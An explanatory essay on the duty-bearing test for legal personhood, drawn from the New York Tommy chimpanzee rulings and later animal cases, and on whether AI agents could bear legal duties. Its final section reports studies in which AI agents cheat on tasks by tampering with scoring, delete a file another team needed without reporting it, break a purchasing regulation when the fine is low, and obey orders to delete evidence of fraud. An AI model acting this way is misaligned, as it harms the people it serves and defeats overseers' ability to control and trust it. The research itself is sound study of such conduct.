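# The duty-bearing test for legal personhood in the Tommy chimpanzee ruling, applied to AI systems

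## The Tommy ruling and what it requires of a legal person

In law, a person is an entity that can hold rights, duties or both. Adult human beings, companies and cities are all legal persons. Lawyers disagree about whether an entity must be able to hold both rights and duties to qualify. A New York appeals court took the stricter view in a much-cited ruling in December 2014. It refused to treat Tommy, a captive chimpanzee, as a legal person, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, submit to social responsibilities or answer to a court for what they do. Judges have since repeated this requirement, known as the duty-bearing test, in cases about elephants and other chimpanzees. Lawyers and philosophers now ask what it implies for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Such a system can read and follow a rule, but a court may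 find it hard to hold the system to account.

Tommy's case was a petition for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a detained person, or someone acting for them, challenges the legality of the detention. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit that seeks basic legal rights for some animals, filed the petition in December 2013 against Patrick Lavery and others, who kept Tommy on their property in Gloversville, New York. The Project objected to the animal laws themselves and did not accuse the owners of breaking them. It submitted affidavits from experts who said chimpanzees have autonomy, self-awareness and self-determination, and it asked the court to widen the common-law meaning of "person" to protect Tommy's liberty. The trial judge declined to make the owners justify holding him, and the Project appealed.

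### From precedent to duties

Peters (2014) wrote the opinion in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* for all five appeal judges. New York's legislature had not defined "person" in the habeas corpus statute, so she turned to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. She found no decision, in New York or in English common law, that treated an animal as a person for habeas corpus purposes. This lack of precedent did not "end the inquiry", because judges had extended the writ before.

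Her next step was historical. Societies have tied rights to obligations, she wrote, and the tie comes from the social contract: society extends rights, and its members agree, openly or by implication, to submit to social responsibilities. Here she relied on two articles by Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, who connected rights to moral agency, the capacity to act as morality requires. She then collected definitions of "person" from *Black's Law Dictionary* and from court decisions in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, all of which mention rights and duties together. Chimpanzees, "needless to say", have no capacity for duties, and this made it inappropriate to give them rights such as liberty. (A footnote deals with humans who cannot bear duties either.)

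Peters wrote that chimpanzees cannot "bear any legal duties, submit to societal responsibilities or be held ...". She did not distinguish between these capacities, which makes no difference for a chimpanzee, since it lacks all three. But an entity can have one without another. It bears a legal duty if the law commands or forbids it to do something. It submits to societal responsibilities if it accepts such demands and lives by them, which is the member's side of the social contract. It is legally accountable if it answers to a court or other authority that can impose a consequence for a breach. A diplomat has a duty to keep to the host country's speed limit, but immunity stops the local courts from trying the diplomat for speeding. A habitual burglar largely fails to submit to societal responsibilities, but the courts still hold him accountable. The case did not require Peters to say how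 the law should treat an entity with only some of these capacities. In the sentence where she gives her reason for refusing rights, she mentions only "legal responsibilities and societal duties", not accountability.

She reasoned that an entity incapable of duties should not receive the rights of a person. She never wrote that an entity capable of duties must receive them, and nothing in her argument supports that claim. She came closest when she remarked that corporations "may be considered legal persons, because they too bear legal duties", but "may" means that personhood is permitted, not required. An entity that passed the test would therefore overcome one objection to its personhood but still need a positive reason for it.

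### One word in *Black's Law Dictionary*

The Project brought a second petition for Tommy in 2015, and soon afterwards one for a chimpanzee named Kiko. Webber rejected both in 2017 in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. The Project published that opinion with its own notes, some of which concern the dictionary.

*Black's* supported its definition of "person" by quoting the legal theorist John Salmond, who defined a person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights and duties". After the 2014 ruling, the Project found the edition of Salmond that the dictionary cited. The Project says that edition defined a person as a being capable of rights *or* duties. It also reports that the dictionary's editors promised to correct the next edition, and that the appeals court refused the Project's request to consider this exchange with the editors.

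Much depends on whether a person must be capable of "rights and duties" or "rights or duties". If both are required, Tommy does not qualify. If either is enough, a court that gave Tommy a right to liberty would thereby make him a person, despite his lack of duties. The "or" wording would also admit an entity with duties and no rights. A Louisiana Supreme Court decision that Peters cited uses both wordings. She quoted its phrase "the attachment of legal rights and duties", while the Project quotes the following page, where a person is "a subject of rights or duties".

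The Project's conclusion that the 2014 ruling had lost a major support seems too strong. Peters also cited the jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote "and", and her social contract argument didn't depend on a dictionary definition. The more serious weakness is that neither "and" nor "or" could have decided the case. Salmond defined a person by what the law *regards* as capable of rights, and the dispute was over how the law ought to regard a chimpanzee.

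### Whose duty goes with whose right

Peters wrote that courts had "always recognized the correlative rights and duties" of legal persons, but a right and its correlative duty ordinarily belong to two different parties. If Ana lends Ben fifty dollars, she has a right to repayment and he has a duty to repay her. She has that right whether or not she owes anything to anybody. In the same way, a right of Tommy's not to be confined would correspond to a duty of the Laverys not to confine him. Lawyers associate this analysis with Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor of the early twentieth century, and the Project relied on him in the second petition. Judge Rowan Wilson took a similar view when he dissented from the majority opinion of DiFiore (2022) in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, a case about an elephant named Happy in New York's highest court. Peters's argument requires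 the same party to have both rights and duties, which does not follow from the ordinary logic of rights.

The best reply came from Richard Cupp, the professor whose articles she had drawn on. His *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr*, filed in November 2016 against the second petition, conceded that not every right needs a matching duty. He argued that Hohfeld's scheme classifies relations between persons once it is settled who the persons are, and that Hohfeld himself assumed they were human. Cupp placed the link between rights and duties at a more basic level, in the terms on which people form a society. The norm is that members have responsibilities as well as rights, whichever right is at stake. A club might similarly reserve its privileges for those its rules can bind, without pairing each privilege with a rule.

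Wilson thought this confused the power to confer rights with the ability to hold them. Humans can confer rights on elephants even though elephants cannot confer rights on humans, and he thought humans already confer many rights on animals. Peters herself ended with a list of New York laws against torturing, abandoning and starving animals. She called these "protections" and rejected a "rights paradigm", though each law imposes a duty on people for an animal's benefit.

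Justice Elizabeth Welch raised a historical objection in her dissent from *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), a Michigan Supreme Court order declining to hear a case about seven chimpanzees. She drew on a brief by Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who argued that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. According to the brief, Locke and Rousseau held that individuals have natural rights before any civil society exists, and that governments exist to protect those rights.

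Cupp had partly answered this years earlier. He wrote that courts do not adopt philosophical theories whole, and that America's founders used Locke as a tool for explaining a democratic society. But without the theory, all that remains is an observation about how human societies have usually arranged things, which a court may respect without treating it as a limit. Cupp's treatment of outsiders points the same way. He accepted that foreigners, and even unlawful enemy combatants, have some rights because they are human, though he added that society asserts some responsibilities over non-citizens too. Still, a bargain among members would not by itself give an enemy combatant any rights, so in that example the rights seem to come mostly from being human.

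### A sense of responsibility

The Project also tried to show that chimpanzees pass the test. It complained that Peters had declared them incapable of duties without any evidence, and with the second petitions it submitted about sixty pages of affidavits from Jane Goodall and five other experts on chimpanzee cognition. The experts said that chimpanzees take on obligations and honour them, both among themselves and in groups that include humans. They also said that chimpanzees keep promises, prefer fair exchanges, respond badly to unequal treatment and ostracise individuals who violate social norms.

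Cupp doubted that much of this was new, since the Project had claimed some moral agency for chimpanzees in 2013. His main answer was that it did not address whether chimpanzees have enough moral agency "to be justly held legally accountable". Ants could probably be seen as having a sense of responsibility towards their colony, he wrote, but nobody assigns them legal duties. In 2012, visitors to the Los Angeles Zoo saw an adult chimpanzee kill a three-month-old chimpanzee, and Cupp was confident that no official had seriously considered pressing charges. He also found support in a joke on a poster in the home office of Steven Wise, the Project's president, that Wise's clients were always innocent.

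Webber agreed that cognitive and social abilities do not amount to a capacity for legal duties. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe had pointed out in his own brief that medieval and early modern courts tried animals for attacking people and eating crops. Webber replied that none of those trials took place in modern times or in New York. This reply is weak, since courts could presumably do again what they once did. Cupp's zoo example has a similar gap. The absence of a prosecution shows that the law does not hold chimpanzees accountable, but it doesn't show whether the law could.

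Webber's other point fills the gap better. Nobody had suggested that a chimpanzee could be fit for trial under New York law, where fitness depends on whether the accused can understand the proceedings or assist in the defence. A court can follow the procedure for trying a pig, but the pig does not take part as a defendant. Cupp's word "justly" suggests the same idea. On this reading, legal accountability requires both an authority able to impose a consequence and a defendant whom it is fair to treat as answerable, and caging or shooting an animal involves only the first. Cupp said in a footnote that when officials confine or kill a dangerous animal, they do so to protect others, without judging the animal blameworthy.

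Webber's remarks on duties carry less weight as precedent than those of Peters. The 2017 opinion first rejects the petitions as repeats of earlier ones, "without even addressing the merits". The Project therefore classed the rest as dicta, or comments that the decision did not need.

### What *Breheny* left standing

New York's highest court declined to hear Tommy's case in 2018, though Judge Eugene Fahey wrote separately to criticise the lower court's reasoning. The court took up the subject four years later in the case of Happy, who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. The Project argued that she could hold rights even if she could not assume duties, so the judges had a clear opportunity to base their decision on the duty-bearing test.

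DiFiore, writing for the majority, reasoned mainly that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by ...". On this reasoning, an animal's intelligence or autonomy is irrelevant. The majority used duties as a supporting argument, writing that legal personhood is "often connected with the capacity" to assume duties as well as enjoy rights, and that nonhuman animals can meet legal obligations "neither individually nor collectively". Peters had written "always" in 2014. DiFiore's "often" is a much weaker claim because it implies exceptions, which the majority did not identify.

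In New York, a nonhuman petitioner could no longer win habeas corpus by showing that it can bear duties. DiFiore wrote that using the writ to extend legal personhood "beyond living humans" was not a matter for the courts. She cited *Lavery* (2014) with approval and did not overrule it, so judges may still give the duty argument as a reason. Its reach outside habeas corpus is uncertain. The Project reads the 2014 ruling as requiring a capacity for duties before an entity can be a person "for any purpose". Parts of the reasoning are that broad, but the conclusion Peters announced concerned only the writ. The test once had force as precedent. In 2015 a trial judge in Manhattan ordered Stony Brook University to justify holding two other chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, and then ruled against the chimpanzees, according to the Project solely because *Lavery* (2014) was binding.

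Courts in other states need not follow the test. A Connecticut appeals court used it in 2019, holding that elephants cannot bear the duties that the state's social compact requires. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a case about five elephants, the Colorado Supreme Court mentioned duties only when describing the Connecticut decision. It based its own ruling on the word "person" in Colorado's habeas corpus statute, which it took to mean a human being. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, a non-precedential Pennsylvania decision, Kunselman (2026) held that five other elephants were "chattels", or movable property, and so had no right to the writ. Kunselman adopted a trial judge's reading of statutes and dictionaries without considering what elephants can be responsible for.

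Michigan is the exception among the recent rulings. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) first held that the common law confined "persons" to human beings and treated captured animals as property, which was enough to defeat the petition for the seven chimpanzees. He then used the duty argument to explain why the law should stay as it was. He called the capacity to give up some natural liberty and conform to the community's laws a "central aspect of personhood", and quoted *Breheny* on the inability of animals to accept legal duties. He also quoted Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could not make covenants with beasts because beasts do not understand human speech. Michigan's Supreme Court let the decision stand in July 2026 without endorsing its reasoning, over Welch's objection that these theories were "antiquated".

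The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard argument on 9 November about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). An intermediate court had ruled against the elephants in January. Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026) summarised the dispute as being about whether "person" always means "human". The justices had not announced a decision by mid-November.

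## Infants, comatose adults and corporations under the same test

Newborn babies and comatose adults can't follow a rule or answer a summons, yet they are legal persons. Anyone who ties personhood to duties therefore has to explain how they qualify.

In a footnote to the 2014 ruling, Peters accepted that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but thought this made no difference because "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". The Project raised the point again in the second appeal, arguing that infants cannot comprehend that they owe duties and a comatose person lacks sentience, yet both have rights. Webber answered in 2017 that they are "still human beings, members of the human community".

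Peters's footnote counts the baby as a person because the baby belongs to a kind of being that can bear duties. This is the group reading of the duty-bearing test. On the individual reading, a court would ask whether this particular entity can bear duties, and the baby would fail. Webber's reply mentions only membership, not ability. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) object to such shifts in *Chimpanzee Rights*, a book by thirteen philosophers. They argue that the New York judges' arguments were invalid because the judges moved between three ideas of a person (a member of the human species, a party to the social contract and a member of the human community).

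### Judge Fahey's objection

Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, agreed with the refusal to hear Tommy's appeal but used the example of infants to criticize the lower courts' reasoning. Even if animals cannot bear duties, he wrote, the same is true of infants and comatose adults, yet no one thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's infant child or a parent with dementia. He cited New York cases of both kinds, from 1875 and 1996.

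He relied on the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between a moral agent, who can act as morality requires, and a moral patient, who can be wronged. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Somebody who locks her in a cellar wrongs her, even though she has never had an obligation to anyone. Habeas corpus exists to stop one wrong, unlawful detention, so it is hard to see why the victim should have to be a moral agent.

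Fahey concluded that the 2017 ruling rested on "nothing more than the premise" that a chimpanzee does not belong to the human species. This criticism fits Webber's sentence, which Fahey quoted, better than it fits Peters's footnote, because Peters at least named an ability that sets the human species apart. But she still has to explain why one human should get credit for an ability that only other humans have.

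Fahey's proposal also involves the species. He would have a court ask directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, and he thought the answer depended on "the intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species". But he used facts about chimpanzees in general as evidence of what Tommy is like, whereas Peters used a fact about humans in general to set aside the traits of a particular human.

### Why treat humans as a group?

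In *Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals*, Cupp (2015) had already defended the group reading. He argued that humans are the only known beings who normally have enough capacity for moral agency to support a society of rights and responsibilities. Humans who fall short of that norm still belong to the community, but even the most intelligent chimpanzee never reaches it. Cupp was following the philosopher Carl Cohen, who treated moral capacity as a feature of humanity, not a test for sorting one human from another.

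Cupp allowed that individual ability matters for particular rights, such as the right to vote, but argued that it should not matter for personhood. He appealed partly to attachment, because people with severe cognitive impairments are other people's parents, siblings and children, everyone has been a child, and anyone may become impaired. He also feared that if courts made chimpanzees persons because of their intelligence, society might over many years come to view the least intelligent humans more as it now views animals.

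Attachment is a good reason to protect every human, but it doesn't explain why only humans can be legal persons, since people are also attached to their dogs and some to their chatbots. The fear that admitting others would weaken protection for humans with limited abilities does count against admitting them, though it is a prediction, and Cupp supported it mainly with similar warnings from other scholars. It applies with some force to AI, because a court that made an AI system a person for following rules well would be basing personhood on an ability that babies lack entirely.

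### The dissents in Happy's case

Judges Wilson and Rivera both rejected the duty argument when they dissented from DiFiore's majority opinion in 2022. Wilson argued that the social contract theory behind it cannot explain the rights of children and profoundly disabled adults if only those able to enter such a contract can have rights. Their membership of the human species does not solve the problem, he wrote, because contract theory does not let some members of a species bind others without their consent. He thought children and profoundly disabled adults have rights "simply because we, as a society, want to" grant them, whether out of charity, religion or fear of eugenics.

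Wilson was describing how legal rights come about, so he needed only the fact that lawmakers and judges constantly give rights to beings without duties. His description can be accurate even though it seems to offer a baby little protection, since a society might stop wanting to give it rights.

Wilson also doubted that "bearing responsibilities" has a clear meaning. He cited an estimate that 70 per cent of Americans have committed an offence that could put them in jail, and remarked that Happy, who could trample her keepers, knows not to hurt them. Neither example proves much, because a shoplifter can bear the duty he breaks, and Happy may be gentle without thinking she owes it to anyone.

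Rivera concluded that the "rights and duties" framework has no support in the way courts have used habeas corpus. Judges had made the writ available to enslaved people whom the law treated as property, to wives whose legal existence merged into their husbands', and in 1879 to Native Americans who, according to the federal government, were not persons under the law. Most of these examples are weaker evidence than she needed, because enslaved people and wives lacked many rights but still bore duties, since courts could punish them for crimes. Her mention of minors and people with cognitive disabilities is a stronger objection to the test.

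She also called the majority's main reasoning, that the writ protects humans because they are humans, "question begging in its purest form", since the court had to decide whether anyone other than humans has rights the law ought to recognise. The same objection applies to Webber's remark about the human community.

### Which group does an AI belong to?

On the individual reading, an AI agent that can read a contract, work out what it requires and do it might pass where a baby fails. Few people would accept a rule that made the AI a person and the baby a thing. A court could avoid that result by letting an entity qualify through either its own ability or membership of a qualifying group. DiFiore's statement that animals can meet legal obligations "neither individually nor collectively" hints at this approach, though she did not develop it. She had no need to mention individuals if only the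 group counted.

The group reading requires someone to decide which group an AI belongs to. The judges in the animal cases treated species as the obvious group, but they could have chosen great apes, which include both chimpanzees and humans, who can bear duties. AI systems have no customary grouping like species.

The group might be the copies of a single model that run at the same time for different customers. These copies have nearly the same abilities, so testing the group would give nearly the same result as testing one copy. Or the group might be all AI models, including spam filters and chess programs, and many of its members cannot read a law. Under Cupp's standard, which is the norm for the kind, a capable agent could then fail because too many other members lack the ability. It might pass under the wording of Peters's footnote, since AI models "collectively" have the ability if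 some of them do, but spam filters would then pass too. If the group is all human artefacts, it also includes bridges and toasters. Cupp's standard excludes the whole group, including the agent, and a judge who applied the footnote literally would need a reason to exclude toasters.

A court might choose the group by asking what makes a group matter. Cupp said that humans as a kind have special significance because only they can rationally take part in a society such as ours. But if that ability is what matters, the natural group for a capable AI is all beings who have it, which excludes the baby. Cupp also limited his claims, several times, to beings "of which we are presently aware". If a kind of AI appeared whose members were normally moral agents, his argument from the norm would favour admitting it, but his argument from attachment would not, or at least not for the same reasons.

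If membership of the human community decides personhood, as Webber's reply suggests, no AI can pass the test, even if it bears duties perfectly. This rule is certain, but it makes the ability to bear duties irrelevant to personhood, since a comatose adult is a person without it.

### Rights without duties

An AI's claim to rights may not depend on the duty-bearing test. Sebo (2025), in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, takes the broad view that having rights can be enough to make a being a legal person. Sebo, a New York University philosopher who co-wrote *Chimpanzee Rights*, applies Fahey's distinction to law by separating legal agents, who can have duties, from legal patients, who can have rights. Most adults are both. A baby is only a legal patient, and some future AI systems might be legal patients too.

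His case for AI personhood starts from uncertainty. He considers four possible bases for personhood: species, contracts, communities and capacities. The last three each have a strict version, which would exclude many humans, and a looser version, which could include some nonhumans. On the strict contract view, for example, only rational agents who can make the agreement have rights, while on the looser view these agents can also grant rights to those who can't.

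Sebo then tries probabilities that he considers too sceptical. He gives the species view a one in four chance of being correct, and each of the six other versions one in eight. He assumes that AI systems have no chance of being persons on the species view or on any strict version, and a one in eight chance on each looser version. Their overall chance of being persons is then 3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64, or roughly one in twenty. Since he thinks even a one in a thousand chance of harm deserves some weight, he concludes that the law should treat many future AI systems as persons if it keeps only two categories, persons and nonpersons.

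The calculation depends on the probability that a contract theory of personhood is correct, which nobody knows how to measure. A sceptic could also accept the one-in-twenty figure and respond with something less than personhood, such as a welfare law. Sebo allows for this, saying that many AI systems might belong in a middle category if the law had one.

In his argument, the important facts are whether a system can feel pleasure or pain, or perhaps whether it pursues goals of its own, and no longer whether it obeys the law. A system that could suffer might gain a good deal from this argument even if it couldn't follow a single rule, while a perfectly law-abiding agent with no interests would gain nothing.

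In a footnote drawing on a brief by British legal academics, Wilson described a related divide in lawyers' theories of rights. The interest theory requires a right to serve an interest of its holder, while the will theory requires the holder to have some control over other people's duties, though a representative may exercise that control. An AI agent that could instruct a lawyer might come close to satisfying the will theory long before anyone knew whether it had interests.

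### Corporations and the order of events

Corporations are legal persons although they feel nothing and have no bodies. Like Peters, DiFiore explained this by the duties they bear "in exchange for legal rights". She added that corporations are legal constructs through which people act, and that they have no right to habeas corpus because nobody can hold a corporation in custody. Rivera replied that if the law can treat something without a body as a person, it can also hear an animal's claim to bodily freedom. Both judges assumed that a legal person can have some rights without having others. A company can sue for a debt but cannot seek habeas corpus, and a legislature could give an AI system a similarly limited set of rights and duties.

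However, Peters may have had the order backwards. Suppose three friends run a bakery and owe the rent themselves. They register a company, which signs a new lease, and now the company owes the rent, though the friends and the ovens haven't changed. The company can bear duties because the law has made it a person, so its capacity to bear them can hardly be the reason for making it one.

American courts have used this circular reasoning with other artificial entities. To decide whether one is a legal person, they have considered whether it can own property, make contracts, incur debts or be held responsible for breaking the law, but most of these abilities come from having legal status. At other times courts have inferred an entity's rights from its personhood without first saying what made it a person.

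Some legal theorists would deny that the reasoning is circular. Churches and trade unions made decisions and kept agreements before any statute recognised them, so on this view the law recognises something that already exists. The disagreement arises partly because "capacity" can mean either a legal capacity, which a statute can grant, or a practical ability to understand a demand and meet it.

A baby can have a legal duty without being able to carry it out. A baby who inherits a rented house can owe income tax on the rent, and a guardian files the return. New York already lets people set up trusts for their pets, and its legislature could presumably tax a chimpanzee's trust fund in the chimpanzee's name. If legal capacity were enough, such a statute would let Tommy pass the test. Peters must have meant the practical ability to carry out duties, but a corporation has that ability only through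 its people.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish two kinds of legal person in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist independently of the law, which only recognises them. They argue that when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is, strictly speaking, an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. AI systems are also currently objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter.

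A legislature could create a fictional person around an AI system, and no judge would then need to ask what the system understands. Advocates could instead ask a court to recognise the system itself because of what it is, as the Nonhuman Rights Project did for Tommy. The duty-bearing test would matter much more in the second case. Yet natural persons include babies, who have rights even though they cannot bear duties in practice.

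The corporate example helps supporters of AI personhood mainly because it shows that a legal person needs no mind. Opponents who say that an AI system lacks consciousness have to explain why this doesn't disqualify a company. They can answer that every corporation depends on humans. Cupp calls corporations proxies for the rights and duties of their human stakeholders. When a new regulation comes into force, people read it on the company's behalf and decide whether to comply.

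Like corporations, AI agents depend on people, who build them and set them to work. Such an agent looks like a tool of people and companies that already have duties, and making it a separate legal person might do little except shield them from those duties. If an agent acts with nobody directing it, its own abilities matter more, but it also no longer resembles a corporation.

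## Whether an AI agent can understand and follow legal duties

Suppose a small hotel gives an AI agent a purchasing account and tells it to buy supplies as cheaply as it can while staying within the law. The agent compares prices, writes to suppliers, reads their terms and places orders. If the state passes a rule about cleaning products, the agent can read it the same day and change what it buys. Tommy could do none of this, so the judges in his case never had to decide how much understanding a duty requires.

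For now, the hotel bears the legal duties, so the supplier sues the hotel if an order goes unpaid. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent under the common law, where "agent" means someone with authority to act on another's behalf.

### Martin's four questions

In an unfinished draft, *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, the independent researcher Stephen Martin tries to turn the courts' language into questions a judge could ask about an AI. He treats each kind of legal person as having its own bundle of rights and duties, in which some rights come only with duties attached. When an entity claims a right, the court would ask whether it can understand that right and exercise it of its own accord, and then whether it can understand and keep the matching duty. He also asks whether a court could impose consequences for a breach. The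 hotel's agent might claim a right to make contracts with suppliers, and the matching duty would be to pay for what it orders.

Martin defines "capacity" generously, as being able to do something through some series of physically possible and legal actions. People often sign contracts they only half understand, but the contracts still bind them if they had a reasonable chance to consult a lawyer. By the same standard, an agent that misread a supplier's terms would still have the capacity to understand them if it could have looked them up.

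Martin takes this idea from cases about people whose abilities were in doubt. In *Dusky v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is fit for trial only if he has "sufficient present ability" to consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lets people escape some contracts they could not understand because of mental illness. For rights, Martin relies on *Cruzan*, a Supreme Court case about a woman in a persistent vegetative state. The court wrote that an incompetent patient cannot make an "informed and voluntary choice" to refuse treatment, and Martin infers that the ability to make such a choice is necessary for legal personhood.

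This inference goes too far because competence doctrines don't determine who counts as a legal person. Nancy Cruzan was a legal person throughout her case, and so is a defendant who is unfit for trial. Courts use these doctrines to decide what someone can do alone, having already assumed that they are a person. The doctrines could still help a judge decide whether an AI agent should have the power to sign contracts.

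The question about keeping duties has a similar problem, because contract law gives less support than Martin supposes to the idea that an entity must be able to keep a duty before it can owe one. Martin borrows an example from the legal theorist William Lucy, in which a modern Caligula orders a horse to educate children. The order is pointless because the horse can't obey it. But under the contract case that Martin cites, impossibility excuses a broken promise only if nobody could do what was promised, not if just the particular promisor can't. People can teach children, so the horse's inability is of the second kind.

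Martin wants his framework to reach the same results as past cases, so infants are a serious test of it. He accepts that they may be persons with rights but no duties. But a baby also fails his questions about rights, since she can't understand a right to sue or choose to use it, and an adult has to sue for her. She could pass if growing up counted as a series of possible actions. But then an AI agent that can't follow a contract might also pass, because further training could teach it to, while a comatose adult with no prospect of recovery would still fail. The questions seem more useful for deciding which powers to give an entity than for deciding whether it is a person.

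Martin would require the entity to prove its capacities. Otherwise, he writes, every cow and chicken could buy a shotgun until somebody proved that it would never understand the right to bear arms. Courts ordinarily presume that adult humans are competent, so the hotel's agent would face a harder test than the hotel's owner. That seems reasonable for a new kind of entity, particularly if its makers might profit from its passing.

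### Duties without rights

An AI agent could also owe duties without gaining any rights. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose this for future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it, whether or not the law also gives it rights. They argue that if an agent can read a law, reason about it and adjust its conduct, the law can reasonably require it to comply. They compare such an agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade. They accept that we don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but think it would be reasonable to require this one to retract.

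Suppose the hotel's human purchasing manager gets a discount by telling a supplier in an email that the hotel is a charity. The manager is personally liable, even if the owner ordered the lie. An AI agent that sends the same email breaches no duty of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be unjust if employers could replace people who owe legal duties with agents that owe none.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a rival arrangement that attaches every obligation to an existing legal person and refuses to register an agent whose ownership is unclear. The hotel would then be responsible for the email. It could also be responsible under the legal-actor proposal, which is meant to add to the liability of developers and users. In practice, that proposal would mainly add a legal requirement that people build and use agents that refuse illegal orders. The requirement would apply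 in high-stakes settings such as government, so it might not cover a hotel's purchasing.

Many legal duties involve a mental state, such as knowing that a statement is false, and critics doubt that an AI has mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to pursue some end, which a machine could have without feeling anything. A court could look for evidence of that disposition in the agent's instructions, its written reasoning or its internal workings. Legislators could also write offences for AI agents that require no mental state. The email to the supplier would then break the law because it was false and could be expected to do harm.

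If this proposal is coherent, an entity can have legal duties without having rights, and Peters never claimed otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid calling their legal actor a legal person by relying on a recent edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which still defines a person as having rights *and* duties. The legal actor would be a legal person under Salmond's definition, which requires only rights *or* duties.

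Enslaved people in the United States had legal duties and no rights, a precedent that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. They also ask whether a society could keep withholding rights from AI agents once they became important to its economy. Peters's social contract reasoning gives another reason to grant such rights, because an agent that fulfilled its duties would seem to deserve something in return, unless it has no interests and so cannot benefit. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a less troubling analogue in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality.

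The legal philosopher Visa Kurki offers a way to describe these partial cases in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), which has a chapter on AI. He treats personhood as a cluster of separable features. Some are passive, such as having the law's protection or owning property, and a baby can have them. Others are active, such as making contracts or answering for a wrong. He also separates whether an AI matters for its own sake from questions about its responsibility and its role in commerce. On this account, the hotel's agent could have the power to sign contracts without having a right not to be switched off. Martin also speaks of bundles, but he ties rights more tightly to duties than Kurki, whose approach lets a legislature add one feature at a time.

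### How well agents keep to rules

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Rates differed widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on average, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

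Little of this is lawbreaking, so these rates are only indirect evidence about legal compliance. They do show that AI agents vary too much for a single finding on whether they can follow rules.

Explicit prohibitions reduce forbidden behaviour by AI models, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and the penalty of automatic failure, but four models cheated more after being warned.

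In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a job much like the hotel agent's. Most were open-weight models that a company might adapt for its own use. Each acted as a purchasing assistant, was told to keep costs down, and had to choose one of five vendors for printer toner. In a note, the legal department said that a state regulation now required vendors to hold a certain environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and had no certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, delivered more slowly and sold a worse product.

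Ten of the twelve models chose a certified vendor every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 per cent of runs. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent for its Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100. The fine equalled the saving, so a buyer who chose an uncertified vendor would have lost no money even if an audit had been certain. People can react in a similar way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine.

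Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for one model to 89.5 per cent for another. These figures are hard to interpret as rates of lawbreaking, because the researchers also varied the wording of the rule, and one version said that certification was not mandatory, which would make choosing the cheap vendor lawful. A more telling result is that the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, so they had seldom overlooked it.

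Agents can also assist with serious crime. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents acting for companies by instructing them to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. The Chinese model GLM 4.7 always obeyed and Kimi K2 Thinking obeyed in half the cases, while OpenAI's o3 refused. Most of the models that obeyed wrote about the crime before covering it up. Requests that are not criminal can also cause problems. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of copyright law.

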